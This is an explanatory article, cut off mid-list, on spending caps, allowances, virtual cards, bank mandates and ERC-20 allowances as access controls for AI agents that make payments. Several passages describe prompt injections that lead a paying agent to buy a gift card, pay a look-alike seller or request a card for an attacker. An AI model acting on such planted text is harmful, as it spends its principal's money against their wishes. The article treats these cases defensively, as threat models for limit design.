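# Spending limits and allowances as access control for autonomous agents

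## How a spending limit works as an access-control rule

Software agents now pay for goods and services on behalf of people and companies. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The principal is the person or organisation whose money it spends. Principals who let an agent make payments usually limit how much it can spend, for example per payment or per month. A spending limit is a rule of access control, the part of computer security that deals with who may do what. As with any such rule, the questions to ask are which requests it allows and how much damage they can do.

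A spending limit matters more when people supervise the agent less closely. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four levels of autonomy in *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce by agents. At the first level, the agent only advises, and people make the payments. At the second, it carries out pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and people handle the exceptions. At the third, a delegated agent transacts broadly within policy constraints, and people review its work from time to time. At the fourth, a fully autonomous agent gets only high-level goals and constraints. At the last two levels, nobody checks a payment before the money moves, so the constraints have to block the payments a human approver would otherwise reject.

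To pay, the agent needs a payment credential, which can be a card number, an access token for an account, or the private key that signs for a blockchain wallet. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes a private key as a bearer asset because whoever can sign with it controls the funds, and notes that a finalised transaction on a public blockchain cannot be reversed. According to the paper, standard guidance is to keep valuable long-lived keys out of the agent's process and to put a separate component between the agent's request and the signature.

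Access control happens outside the agent. The agent requests a payment of a certain amount to a certain payee, and a check at a bank, in a wallet or in code on a blockchain permits or refuses it. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never spend more than $50" is not access control, because it works only as long as the agent follows it. An agent may stop following it after a prompt injection, which is text placed in a web page or an email so that the agent takes it for an instruction. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the agent as untrusted from the outset and examines only what the system around it will permit, and spending limits should be assessed the same way.

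For example, an office sends an agent to buy one box of printer paper from an approved supplier by Friday, for at most $40. The office has capped the agent's spending at $50 per payment and $200 per month.

### Two caps and an allowance

The per-transaction cap is the simpler rule. Let v be the amount of a proposed payment and c the cap:

allow if v ≤ c.

A per-payment spending limit checks each payment without counting earlier ones. With a $50 cap, a $51 payment fails, but a hundred $50 payments all go through.

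A cumulative cap needs a memory. Let S be the total that the agent has spent so far and B the most that it may spend, over a period or over the life of the permission:

allow if S + v ≤ B, then add v to S.

With S at $170 and B at $200, a payment of $38 fails, however ordinary the purchase. (Where a cap renews each period, the system also sets S back to zero when a new period starts.)

An allowance is a permission to spend up to an amount R, which the principal grants to a named spender. A draw of v goes through if v ≤ R, and R then falls by v. If R = B − S, an allowance and a cap permit the same draws. However, a cap restricts someone who can already pay, whereas a spender without an allowance can draw nothing. On the Ethereum blockchain, You et al. define an allowance as a standing right for a named spender to move up to the approved amount, to any recipient, until the owner revokes it.

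Designers use the word "budget" for all of these rules, so it helps to check which one a given system applies. *AIP* (2026), an identity protocol for agents that delegate work to one another, puts a budget field into signed tokens. A budget of 50 means that the receiving agent may spend up to 50 cents on the task. This is a ceiling per token, not a running balance. The verifier checks that the declared budget is not negative but doesn't track the agent's total spending, which the specification leaves to the runtime. If the runtime doesn't track it either, several small charges under the same token can add up to more than 50 cents.

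S can also be wrong when requests arrive together. Suppose the office's agent has spent $160 this month and sends two payments of $38 at the same moment. If both checks read S before either payment updates it, each computes $198 and passes, and the month ends at $236. The policy engine in *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents under human control, prevents this by testing the daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserving the new amount in one step, with no other request in between. It follows a fixed sequence, checking the size of the single payment before the totals. *APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for access to online services, computes the day's spending from payments that have settled or that the agent has already used, so a demand for payment alone does not reduce the remaining budget. This total leaves out payments still under way, so another mechanism has to keep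 them within the limit.

### Roles, capabilities and usage control

Many organisations control access by role. Anyone who holds the role of purchasing clerk, for example, may issue orders until an administrator changes that. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) describes how classical access-control models assume that a right allows repeated access until someone explicitly revokes it. A role can permit an agent to pay, but it has no natural way to record that the agent has already paid $170 this month.

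Saltzer and Schroeder's 1970s paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, proves the holder may access the object named on it. An access control list belongs to the object and names those who may use it. (The paper uses "principal" for the entity that receives an authorisation, which here would be the agent. The literature on payments by agents usually uses the word for the one who gives it.) A payment credential works like a capability, since whoever presents it can pay. An allowance that names its spender is closer to a list entry with an amount beside the name. A cumulative cap also has to be used up as the agent spends, which doesn't happen with a plain capability or list entry.

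Usage control, the model that Park and Sandhu proposed, makes room for this. The decision on a request depends on attributes of whoever asks and of whatever they ask for, and some of these attributes are mutable, meaning that the access itself changes them. Among their examples are "$10 worth usage" and five uses per day. One of their worked cases is prepaid digital content, where a subject s wants to exercise a right r on an object o:

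allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r), then credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r).

This becomes the allowance rule if "credit" is the remaining allowance and "value" is the amount of the payment. The per-transaction cap updates nothing, so it belongs with the older static models. Park and Sandhu place role-based access control and the classical mandatory and discretionary kinds in the variant of their model that has no updates.

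*Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, a companion paper by Park, Zhang and Sandhu, sorts attributes by who may change them. When parents limit a child's purchases in an online music store to $20 a month, they set an attribute administratively. The system automatically updates another attribute, the child's credit balance, which falls with each purchase. For an agent's cumulative cap, an administrator sets B and the system updates S. The agent should not be able to change B, and should be able to change S only by spending.

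Park and Sandhu deliberately chose "implies" over "if" for the arrow in the formula above, so that enough credit is necessary for access but not sufficient, and a designer can add other rules. Their model supports such rules, including conditions on the time of day and obligations that someone must fulfil before access begins. Usage control could therefore include the Friday deadline or a manager's approval. A payment system that checks only a cap approves any payment within it, without checking other rules.

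### The most that a capped agent can lose

Assume the worst about the agent: an attacker controls it completely and wants the money. Every payment that passes the check keeps S at or below B, so all further payments together can come to no more than B − S, and nobody can take more than the account holds. Hence

further loss ≤ min(balance, B − S).

If the office's account holds $1,000, with a monthly cap of $200 and a per-transaction cap of $50, an attacker at the start of the month can take $200 in four payments of $50. After $150 of legitimate purchases, the attacker can take only $50 that month. The per-transaction cap alone wouldn't limit the total loss, because the attacker could empty the account in twenty payments of $50. But it does force the attacker to make more payments, which may give somebody time to notice.

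The best argument for spending limits is that they cap how much an agent can spend. The cap holds even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody has to understand why the agent misbehaved. A principal can also work out the maximum before handing over the credential. The cap holds only if every payment passes through the check and the spending is counted correctly.

A spending limit applies to each counter separately. If n agents each have a cap of B on the same account, each can spend B without breaking any rule, so their joint loss can reach n × B, or the account balance if that is smaller. For example, five agents capped at $200 a month each can lose $1,000 a month between them. A single shared counter with a $200 cap limits their joint loss to $200. Splitting a budget when one agent hands work to another also keeps the total within the original cap. In *Concordat* (2026),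 the child agent's allowance comes out of the parent's, and *Token Budgets* (2026) represents a budget as a value that the program cannot duplicate.

### Equal amounts get equal answers

A spending limit cannot distinguish between two payments of the same amount proposed after the same spending history. Suppose p and q are two such payments, each for amount v and each following total spending S. The per-transaction rule compares v with c, and the cumulative rule compares S + v with B. These values are the same for p and q, so either both payments pass or both fail. If the principal wants p but not q, the limit gives the wrong result for one of them, whatever the values of c and B.

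The same argument applies to a limit on the number of payments per day, or an alarm that goes off when an amount is far above the agent's average. These rules also use only amounts and their history, so they give the same answer for p and q. Amounts still provide some evidence, since a thief usually wants more than the price of a box of paper, and a cap can stop a request for $5,000. But among payments of ordinary size, the amount doesn't help distinguish theft from legitimate spending.

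*APort Vault* (2026) is a benchmark for the authorisation of payments by agents. Its most permissive policy allows payments of up to $50,000 to any recipient, so any transfer within that limit counts as correct behaviour. To compare security architectures, the benchmark uses policies that also list approved recipients. One policy lists three, and two others list one each. Without a restriction on recipients, no transfer under the cap could violate the policy, so there would be no violations to measure.

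A spending cap covers only part of what a buyer approves. You et al. define a mandate, a statement of the approved payments, by five terms: a blockchain, an asset, a finite set of payees, a cumulative cap and a time window. A sequence of transfers satisfies the mandate if each transfer uses the specified chain and asset, goes to a listed payee and falls within the window, and if the total does not exceed the cap. If the cap were the only term, an agent could pay anyone at any time until it reached the limit.

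### Setting the number

When the wanted purchases all cost about the same, a principal can set a per-transaction cap tight enough to block most unwanted ones. But if the wanted purchases cost $20, $25, $30 and $180, a cap that allows all four must be at least $180. It then also allows any unwanted purchase of up to $180, which is six times the price of the next most expensive wanted one. A $30 cap limits each unwanted purchase to $30, but it also blocks the $180 order, so somebody has to step in.

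Splitting payments makes the tradeoff worse. An attacker can get around a $30 per-payment cap by taking $180 in six payments, but an honest buyer can seldom persuade a shop to sell a $180 item in six parts. A cumulative cap prevents this but has a similar problem over a longer period. The four purchases total $255, so the monthly cap must be at least that much. In a month when the office needs only the three small items, a $255 cap still allows $180 of unneeded spending.

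In the experiments in *APEX*, a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, compared with a baseline that paid without any policy, and 52.8% of requests succeeded. *APEX* attributes that success rate to the intended blocking of requests that exceeded the budget, not to system failure. These figures show that the limit held, but not how many of the refusals were good ones, because the saving counts all refused spending, whether or not a principal would have wanted the purchase.

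Separate caps for each category help up to a point. The office could allow $40 for paper and $180 for printer parts, but it would then need another rule, not based on amounts, to determine which category a payment belongs to. Exceptions can also raise a limit by accident. In *AESP*, an agent can hold several policies, and a request goes through if any matching policy permits it. Adding a temporary $180 policy to a standing $50 one therefore raises the cap to $180 for every payment the temporary policy covers.

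### Five test payments

Here are five ways the office's agent might carry out the printer paper order, each starting from a monthly total of zero.

| Test payment | Money spent | Departure from the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | $38 | None |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | $38 | Wrong item |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | $38 | Wrong payee |
| 4. The right order, paid five times by a retry loop | $190 | Four payments too many |
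| 5. The right order, paid three weeks late | $38 | Past the deadline |

All five pass both caps because no single payment exceeds $50 and no total exceeds $200. None of the four unwanted ones requires unusual circumstances. A prompt injection on a product page could cause the gift card purchase, and a web address with one letter changed could lead the agent to the look-alike seller. A lost confirmation is enough to start the retry loop, because the agent concludes that its payment has failed and sends it again. A payment queued during an outage may go out long after the office has bought its paper elsewhere.

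The gift card and the look-alike seller are pure cases of the equal-amounts argument. They match the right order in amount and in history, so any caps that admit the right order admit them too. So is the late payment, if the agent has bought nothing in between. (A permission that expires on Friday would stop it, but an expiry date is a rule about time.)

The retry loop is different because its later payments have a different history. Its five payments bring the total to $38, $76, $114, $152 and then $190, and a sixth would bring it to $228 and fail. A monthly cap of $75 would have stopped the loop at its second payment, but it would also have stopped the office from buying a second box on purpose. The loop wastes $152 and leaves only $10 of the month's cap, so the next legitimate order will also fail.

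*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the field's open problems. The four unwanted payments are small instances of it. In each, the credential was valid and the amount was within limits, but the principal did not want the result.

### Rules over fields and rules that need judgement

To separate the right order from the other four, a check has to test both what the payment does and what it is for. This kind of rule is a semantic policy. There are two kinds of semantic policy, and they fail in different ways.

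A typed rule checks fixed fields, and ordinary code can evaluate it. For the printer paper, the office might require that the payee's account number match the approved supplier's, that the payment go out by Friday, and that the agent has not already paid for the same order number. The look-alike seller fails the payee test, the late payment fails the date test, and the retry loop fails at its second attempt. The rule against paying twice is another example of usage control, because a payment changes the "already paid" attribute. The code always returns the same answer for the same fields, so an auditor can predict that answer by reading the rule.

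The gift card passes all three tests. It also satisfies the five-term mandate of You and colleagues, because none of the terms describes the item. A typed rule could catch it if the request carried a product code from a source that there was reason to trust. A code from a deceived agent or a dishonest shop proves little. Typed rules can also block purchases that the office would want. If the supplier has run out of the usual box and offers two half-size packs for the same $38, a rule that requires one particular product code blocks the substitute.

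An interpretive check uses judgement instead. A person or a language model reads the task ("buy one box of printer paper") and the proposed payment ("store credit, $38") and decides whether the payment fits the task. Leaving room for judgement in access control is an old idea. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. An interpretive check can refuse the gift card and accept the half-size packs without a rule that mentions either. It can also get both wrong, and a language model may answer differently on another day. If the model reads the seller's product description, it is exposed to the same kind of planted text that may have misled the agent.

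*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) makes much the same distinction. A rules engine can apply deterministic checks, such as whether an amount is under a cap or a counterparty is on an approved list, and these hard constraints belong as close to the wallet as possible. Semantic judgements need other controls, including confidence bands, anomaly thresholds, signed logs, and a human who can take over doubtful cases. Both kinds of rule can be added to a cap, as Park and Sandhu's "necessary condition" allows. If the language model that checks the office's purchases lets a gift card through, the office can lose at most $50 on that purchase and $200 in a month of such mistakes.

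## Payment cards and bank mandates with spending limits

Employers set spending limits for people long before they set them for software. US federal agencies give many employees a purchase card, a government credit card for small orders. The agency sets a single-purchase limit (a per-transaction cap) and a monthly limit (a cumulative cap) on the card. It can also restrict the card by merchant category code, a four-digit code that classifies a seller by its main business. A hospital might block the codes for casinos and jewellers.

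The single-purchase limit often marks the point where slower procedures begin. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*, Congress created a "micro-purchase" threshold of $2,500 in the 1990s, which rose to $3,000 in 2006 and to $10,000 in 2017. Below the threshold, a cardholder who considers the price reasonable can buy without asking for competing bids. Under the two earlier thresholds, someone who needed $5,000 worth of goods had a reason to disguise one purchase as two to avoid the bidding process.

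Auditors call an order divided to stay under a spending limit a split purchase. Staff at a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital in Charleston divided a $5,483 order for locks and keys into $2,800 for the keys and $2,683 for the locks, and placed the two orders with the same vendor seven minutes apart, according to the Washington Examiner's *South Carolina Veterans Affairs employees misused government purchasing cards, IG finds*.

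### An audit of split purchases

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Potential Inappropriate Split Purchasing at VA New Jersey Health Care* (2016) estimated how common the practice was in one hospital system. The auditors searched 38,192 card transactions from December 2012 to May 2014 for cases in which one cardholder had paid the same vendor several times on the same day, for a combined total above $3,000. They found 5,641 such transactions, worth $10.6 million. They checked the paperwork for a sample of 76 and found that 64 (84%) were inappropriate splits. From this they estimated about 4,750 split purchases worth $8.9 million.

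The 64 payments averaged a little under $2,000, so a typical one was well within a $3,000 cap. The estimate also leaves out anyone who split an order across two days or two cards, because the search covered only payments by one person on one day.

Few of these cardholders seem to have been stealing. The auditors found no fraud, although an earlier criminal investigation of the hospital system's engineering service had led to convictions. Some of the money went on lawn care and laboratory tests, which the hospitals needed but should have bought through competitive contracts. At least ten of the 19 cardholders in the sample said they knew the policy, and eight of those ten split purchases anyway. *Government Purchase Cards*, a government-wide review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases, but 22% of the transactions it sampled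 lacked complete documentation.

People can also split purchases without meaning to evade a limit. The VA Office of Inspector General (2017) examined another group of VA hospitals, where staff kept buying restroom supplies from the same vendor after its contract had expired, making 18 split purchases worth about $73,000. The cardholders did not clearly understand what counted as a split, and the officials who approved the payments did not question orders that looked routine. An agent with a $50 cap that needs two $45 toner cartridges could likewise place two orders simply because that is an obvious way to finish its task.

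The auditors' search rule would also work as a spending limit. For all payments on one card to one merchant on one day, with amounts v₁, v₂ and so on, and a limit L:

flag if v₁ + v₂ + … > L.

A card issuer that applied this rule before paying would enforce a daily cap per merchant. With L at $50, the second toner order would fail, but the office could still buy another box of paper from the same shop next week. Unlike flagging, however, blocking can stop proper payments. In the New Jersey sample, 12 of the 76 flagged payments were not found to be improper, and an automatic block would have stopped those too.

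### A virtual card from issue to settlement

A virtual card is a card number without the plastic. A company can have one issued for a single agent or even a single task, with its own limits. For the office's agent, the process would run as follows:

1. The office asks a card issuer for a new number and attaches rules to it: $50 per payment, $200 per month, office-supply merchants only, and a closing date. The agent, or a separate component that fills in the checkout form, receives the card number, security code and printed expiry date.
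2. At the supplier's checkout, the agent submits these details. The supplier's payment processor sends an authorisation request through the card network to the issuer. The request contains the amount, the currency and the time, along with the merchant's name, identifier, location and category code.
3. The issuer compares the request with the rules and approves or declines it, normally within seconds.
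4. If it approves, the issuer places a hold on $38, which reduces what remains for other payments.
5. The supplier later submits the final amount, often when it ships the paper, and the money moves. This is settlement.

The decision in the third step combines several tests. Let m be the merchant's category, M the set of permitted categories, t the time of the request and T the closing date. With the other letters as before:

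allow if v ≤ c and S + v ≤ B and m ∈ M and t ≤ T.

Here S has to include open holds as well as settled payments, or orders still under way would escape the cap.

Settlement can still push spending over the cap, because the final amount may exceed the hold. When a merchant settles for s after a hold of h, the running total becomes S − h + s. If s is larger than h, this total can exceed B even though every authorisation passed. Restaurants add tips after authorisation, and a fuel pump may request a nominal amount before it measures how much fuel the driver takes. The previous section's formula for maximum loss is therefore less exact for cards. It is more reliable if the card is restricted to merchants that charge the authorised amount.

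The issuer usually does not see what the agent bought. The authorisation request identifies the shop and the amount but not the items, so $38 of paper and a $38 gift card produce the same request. Some merchants send itemised data for corporate and government cards, but it normally arrives with settlement, after the issuer has approved the payment. An accountant can then use it to find a bad purchase.

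A merchant category code doesn't control what an agent buys, because it describes the seller. A shop with an office-supply code may also sell laptops, snacks and gift cards. Some issuers can lock a card to one merchant, and a single-use card closes after its first approved payment. The merchant lock generally checks the merchant identifier in the payment request, not the web address the agent visited. If a marketplace charges customers itself, the identifier may belong to the marketplace, and the lock then allows purchases from every seller there.

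Card networks are also working on credentials made for agents. The plan that Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 includes card credentials tied to a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Tying a credential to one agent should make it harder to use if stolen, but it doesn't help when the authorised agent buys the wrong thing.

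### Approval of each purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. For now, it relies on the user's approval rather than standing limits. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the first wallet that both keeps card details from the agent and "requires a security check for every purchase". OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It is initially available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States through dots, OpenAI's personal agents.

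A ChatGPT Wallet user adds a card once, then approves each purchase. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Tyagi, in *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*, adds that the user can see the merchant and any shipping or recurring-payment terms.

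The approval screen thus shows the items, which the card issuer usually can't see. A user who expects a box of paper and sees "gift card" can refuse, whatever the amount. In the terms of the previous section, this is an interpretive check by a person. It works if the screen accurately describes the order and the user reads it. (Tying a payment to the exact contents of an approved cart is the purpose of the signed mandates that a later section covers.)

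Users may soon stop reading the approval request. Forestell, a Visa executive, told Fortune (2026) that most agent purchases would at first involve a notification asking the customer to approve. He then imagined the customer approving a thousand times, until the agent offers to "just not check". The VA officials who approved the restroom orders had a similar problem, since every order looked like the one before. If users approve out of habit, the security check still proves who approved the payment, but it is weak evidence that they wanted it.

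OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that users would approve these purchases in advance, under extra safeguards that build on the biometric checks and authorisation records. The first release includes none of these delegation features. The planned limits resemble those on a government purchase card, whose issuer applies category rules by merchant code. The wallet already displays the items, so it could apply the rules to the goods themselves. An "office supplies" rule could then refuse a gift card from a stationer.

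A purchase the user has approved can still fail. According to Constantin, OpenAI warns that websites may accidentally block agents and that fraud systems may flag agents' legitimate purchases. These systems protect the shop and the bank. They assess purchases using signals such as the device and the pattern of purchases, without information about the task the user gave the agent.

### Standing permissions on a bank account

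A bank account can have similar limits without a card. In the UK, a variable recurring payment lets an authorised payment firm start payments from a customer's account under a consent that the customer has approved once with the bank. Under the UK's Open Banking Standard, the technical rules that banks and payment firms follow, the consent can set these terms:

- the maximum amount of an individual payment
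- one or more limits per period, such as a day, a week or a month
- the dates when the consent starts and expires
- the account that receives the money

A UK office could enter its rules almost directly: a limit of £50 per payment and £200 per month, payments only to the supplier's account, and an end date of Friday. The bank checks each payment against these terms, and the customer can withdraw consent early. The regulator first required the largest banks to support these payments for "sweeping", or moving money between a customer's own accounts. Payments to businesses depend on commercial arrangements between banks and payment firms.

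Naming the receiving account restricts payees more precisely than a merchant category code does. A look-alike seller with a different account number fails the check, even if it copies the real seller's website and trading name exactly. But the bank doesn't see the items, and the consent has no field for the number of payments. If the amounts fit the limits, the bank can't distinguish a second payment for the same order from any other payment.

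The Paypers reports that users of Cashfree Wallet, from the Indian payments company Cashfree, set a budget for each task, along with rules on the payment amount, the number of payments and how long the agent's permission lasts. Users get an alert for every payment and can revoke access at any time. The agent never receives their card or bank details. The wallet launched with bill payments, and Cashfree plans to add travel, food, groceries and online shopping.

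If K is the number of payments allowed and N the number already made, the added rule is:

allow only if N + 1 ≤ K, then add 1 to N.

For the paper, K would be 1. The rule is as simple as a spending cap, and it stops a repeated payment without anyone having to guess what a month's purchases will cost.

Setting the budget by task also helps when purchases differ widely in price. A $180 order gets a $180 budget, and a $20 order gets a $20 budget. However, this makes more work for the principal, who has to approve a new permission each time.

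India's main instant payment system, UPI, already offered a similar choice for people who pay on behalf of relatives or friends. Google (2024) describes two versions of this feature, UPI Circle, in Google Pay. With partial delegation, the account holder approves every payment request. With full delegation, the other person pays independently within a monthly limit of up to ₹15,000. ChatGPT Wallet started with the equivalent of partial delegation, and something closer to full delegation is planned. Cashfree's task permissions fall between the two, because the user approves each task but not each payment.

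### Who bears the loss

When a payment fits the limits but the principal didn't want it, somebody has to absorb the cost. Under a VA rule for its own staff, a split order that exceeds a cardholder's authority does not bind the government unless an official later ratifies it. A private buyer usually can't stop a payment this way. By the time the buyer objects, the shop may already have the money, and the buyer has to ask the bank to reverse the payment.

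Two federal rules govern most such requests by US consumers. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit what the consumer pays when a payment is unauthorised:

| | Debit card or bank transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on the consumer's liability | $50 after a prompt report of a lost or stolen card, otherwise up to $500 | $50 |
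| Effect of waiting | Possible liability for all later transfers if the consumer does not report one within 60 days of the statement | The $50 limit still applies to unauthorised use |
| Goods that never arrive | Not an error under the regulation, though card-network rules may help | A billing error that the consumer can dispute |

The consumer's protection therefore depends largely on what "unauthorised" means. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has permission. According to the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if such a person, for example a family member or co-worker, exceeds the authority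 given. Regulation Z has a similar definition but also recognises implied and apparent authority, so a cardholder can be responsible for charges by someone who reasonably appeared to have permission.

These definitions are hard to apply to an agent because both refer to a person, and an agent is software. A bank could argue that the agent is the consumer's tool, like a browser that fills in saved card details, so the consumer initiated the payment. Or it could compare the agent to the co-worker who borrowed the card and bought too much. Under either argument, the consumer bears the loss.

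The consumer has a better argument after a prompt injection, because a stranger caused the payment. The commentary on Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who plants text on a web page may never obtain the card number or token, since the agent makes the payment with a credential that the consumer gave it on purpose. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether the attacker or the agent "initiated" the transfer.

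The consumer's own limit can make the claim harder to prove, because a $38 payment looks like one they agreed to if they approved payments of up to $50. The limit alone doesn't show that the permission was for paper. The approval record in ChatGPT Wallet gives a bank more evidence. It should help a user whose card was charged for something other than the items on the screen, but it would probably count against a user who approved a gift card without reading.

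Suppose a consumer placed the printer-paper order with a credit card. If the look-alike seller sends nothing, the consumer can dispute the charge as goods not delivered, without proving that the agent lacked authority. The gift card is harder to dispute, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered and the consumer now has $38 of store credit, which looks like a benefit. If the supplier took five payments in the retry loop and sent one box, four charges are billing errors. If it sent five boxes, each charge matches a delivery, and the consumer has to rely on the supplier's returns policy. The late order has the same problem, because the supplier may have delivered promptly after receiving an order the consumer no longer wanted.

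The office in the example has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E applies only to accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The $50 limit in Regulation Z covers business credit cards, but an organisation whose employees have ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. Most of the other dispute rights in Regulation Z don't apply to business credit. The office would have to rely on its contract with the issuer and on the card network's chargeback procedure for reversing payments.

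Chargebacks are still a good reason to give an agent a card. Patel and Kalachev's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* lists deferred settlement, chargebacks and merchant fees among the trade-offs of using cards. If an agent buys the wrong thing, deferred settlement gives its principal time to notice, and chargebacks provide a way to dispute the purchase. Instant bank transfers usually offer less of both, as do the stablecoin wallets described in a later section.

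### The five test payments on cards and bank permissions

Suppose the office gives its agent a monthly virtual card with the usual caps of $50 per payment and $200 per month, restricted to office-supply merchants. Alternatively, it issues a single-use card for at most $40, locked to the approved supplier and closed after Friday. For comparison, the table also includes a variable recurring payment and a task permission like those in Cashfree Wallet. The variable recurring payment has the same caps as the monthly card, names the supplier's account and expires on Friday. The task permission allows one payment of up to $40 until Friday. (All amounts are in dollars to keep the comparison simple.)

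| Test payment | Monthly card | Single-use card | Variable recurring payment | Task permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The right order | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. A gift card from the same supplier | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Payment to a look-alike seller | Passes if the seller has an office-supply code | Fails | Fails | Passes unless a separate rule fixes the payee |
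| 4. Five payments by a retry loop | All five pass | Only the first passes | All five can pass | Only the first passes |
| 5. The right order, three weeks late | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Most that the agent can spend | $200 per month | $40 | $200 before expiry | $40 |

The category restriction is a weak defence against the look-alike seller. A merchant's payment processor assigns the category code according to the merchant's line of business, so a fraudster who opens an account as a stationer may get a permitted code. The restriction works better against a thief who copies the card number and tries to buy electronics from another seller.

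On the monthly card, the retry loop resembles the split purchases in New Jersey because one cardholder pays one vendor several times on the same day. A daily limit of $50 per merchant would stop the second payment, which would bring the day's total to $76. An issuer could also check for payments that match an earlier one. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit of a federal card programme that searched for payments with the same date, merchant, card number and amount. The audit found 1.8 million potential duplicates worth more than $400 million, though some were presumably separate purchases at the same price. An issuer that declined every match would also stop an employee from buying a second $38 box that afternoon.

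Variable recurring payments are partly protected against duplicate payments caused by retries. The Open Banking Standard requires the payment firm to attach a unique key to each request, so resending a request with the same key doesn't create a second payment. This works if the software repeats the original request after losing the confirmation. If the agent instead returns to the shop and places a new order, the request gets a new key and the bank treats it as a new payment.

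The late payment shows why a card needs a closing date separate from its expiry date, which gives only a month and a year and may be years away. To enforce a Friday deadline, the issuer has to refuse new authorisations after Friday but still let the supplier settle a payment authorised in time. Otherwise a supplier that took the order on Friday and shipped it on Monday might not get paid.

The single-use card stops three of the four unwanted payments and lowers the maximum loss from $200 to $40, assuming the payment settles at the authorised amount. But it can also block a correct order. Some shops first send a small or zero-value request to check that a card works, and an issuer that counts this as the single use will decline the purchase. A supplier that ships from two warehouses may charge for each parcel, in which case the second charge fails. A delivery fee could raise a $38 order to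 $42, above the limit. To avoid these failures, the office could allow two payments or raise the limit to $50, though that would let through a second retry or a somewhat larger mistake.

An office that buys paper once a month could have a person create each single-use card. Creating cards by hand would soon delay an agent that places hundreds of orders, so the office might let the agent request its own. But if the agent can choose each card's merchant, amount and closing date, a prompt injection can make it request a card for a look-alike seller. A component outside the agent then has to decide which cards to issue and track their combined total.

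## Token allowances on Ethereum

On the Ethereum blockchain, the closest equivalent to a single-use card is an allowance for the supplier. A token contract is a program on the blockchain that records how many units of a token each address owns. It changes those records when someone calls one of its functions and the call meets the conditions in its code.

The examples here use USDC, a token designed to stay worth one dollar. Like most tokens on Ethereum, it follows the interface that Vogelsteller and Buterin (2015), in *ERC-20*, proposed. Three of the interface's functions deal with allowances:

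- `approve(spender, value)` lets the spender withdraw up to that value from the caller's account, in one draw or several.
- `allowance(owner, spender)` returns the amount that the spender may still withdraw.
- `transferFrom(from, to, value)` moves tokens out of the owner's account when the spender calls it.

Suppose the office holds 1,000 USDC and approves 40 for its paper supplier:

| Call | Office's balance | Supplier's balance | `allowance(office, supplier)` |
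|---|---|---|---|
| Before any call | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Office calls `approve(supplier, 40)` | 1,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Supplier calls `transferFrom(office, supplier, 38)` | 962 | 38 | 2 |
| Supplier makes the same call again, which fails | 962 | 38 | 2 |
| Supplier calls `transferFrom(office, courier, 2)` | 960 | 38 | 0 |

The approval moves no money and sets none aside. The office could approve 40 USDC for each of fifty suppliers, or 2,000 in all, while holding only 1,000. Only the suppliers who drew first would be paid.

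In the last row, the supplier sends 2 USDC to a courier the office has never heard of. The call succeeds because the allowance limits who can draw the money but not where it goes. The bank consent in the previous section, by contrast, fixes the receiving account. With an allowance, anyone who steals the supplier's key can send the remaining amount to any address.

An allowance consists of a spender, a token and an amount. The token needs no field because each token contract handles only its own token. An allowance also has no field for an expiry date or for what the money is meant to buy. If the supplier had stopped after drawing 38 USDC, it could still collect the other 2 next year.

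Software can set the wrong allowance if it converts the amount incorrectly. Token contracts count in base units. One dollar of USDC is one million base units, according to You and colleagues, so 40 USDC is written as 40,000,000. Other tokens use eighteen decimal places instead of six. Software that used eighteen for a 40 USDC allowance would approve 40 trillion dollars, and the contract would accept it.

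The office could also make its agent the spender. It would keep the tokens in an account whose key the agent never holds and approve 200 USDC for the agent's address. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of authorisation as enforced at the asset layer, meaning that the token contract checks it. The agent gets a cumulative cap of $200 but no per-transaction cap, so it can spend everything in one payment. To renew the cap each month, the office has to approve it again. Because the spender picks the recipient, a prompt injection can direct the money to anyone. An allowance for the supplier is safer in this respect, since the agent can't draw on it.

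### Changing an allowance from 100 to 50

A second call to `approve` overwrites the first, whatever the spender has drawn in the meantime. Vladimirov and Khovratovich, in *ERC20 API*, showed how a spender can exploit this. Suppose the office has approved 100 USDC and now decides that 50 is enough:

1. The office sends `approve(supplier, 50)`. The transaction waits to enter a block, and the supplier can see it waiting.
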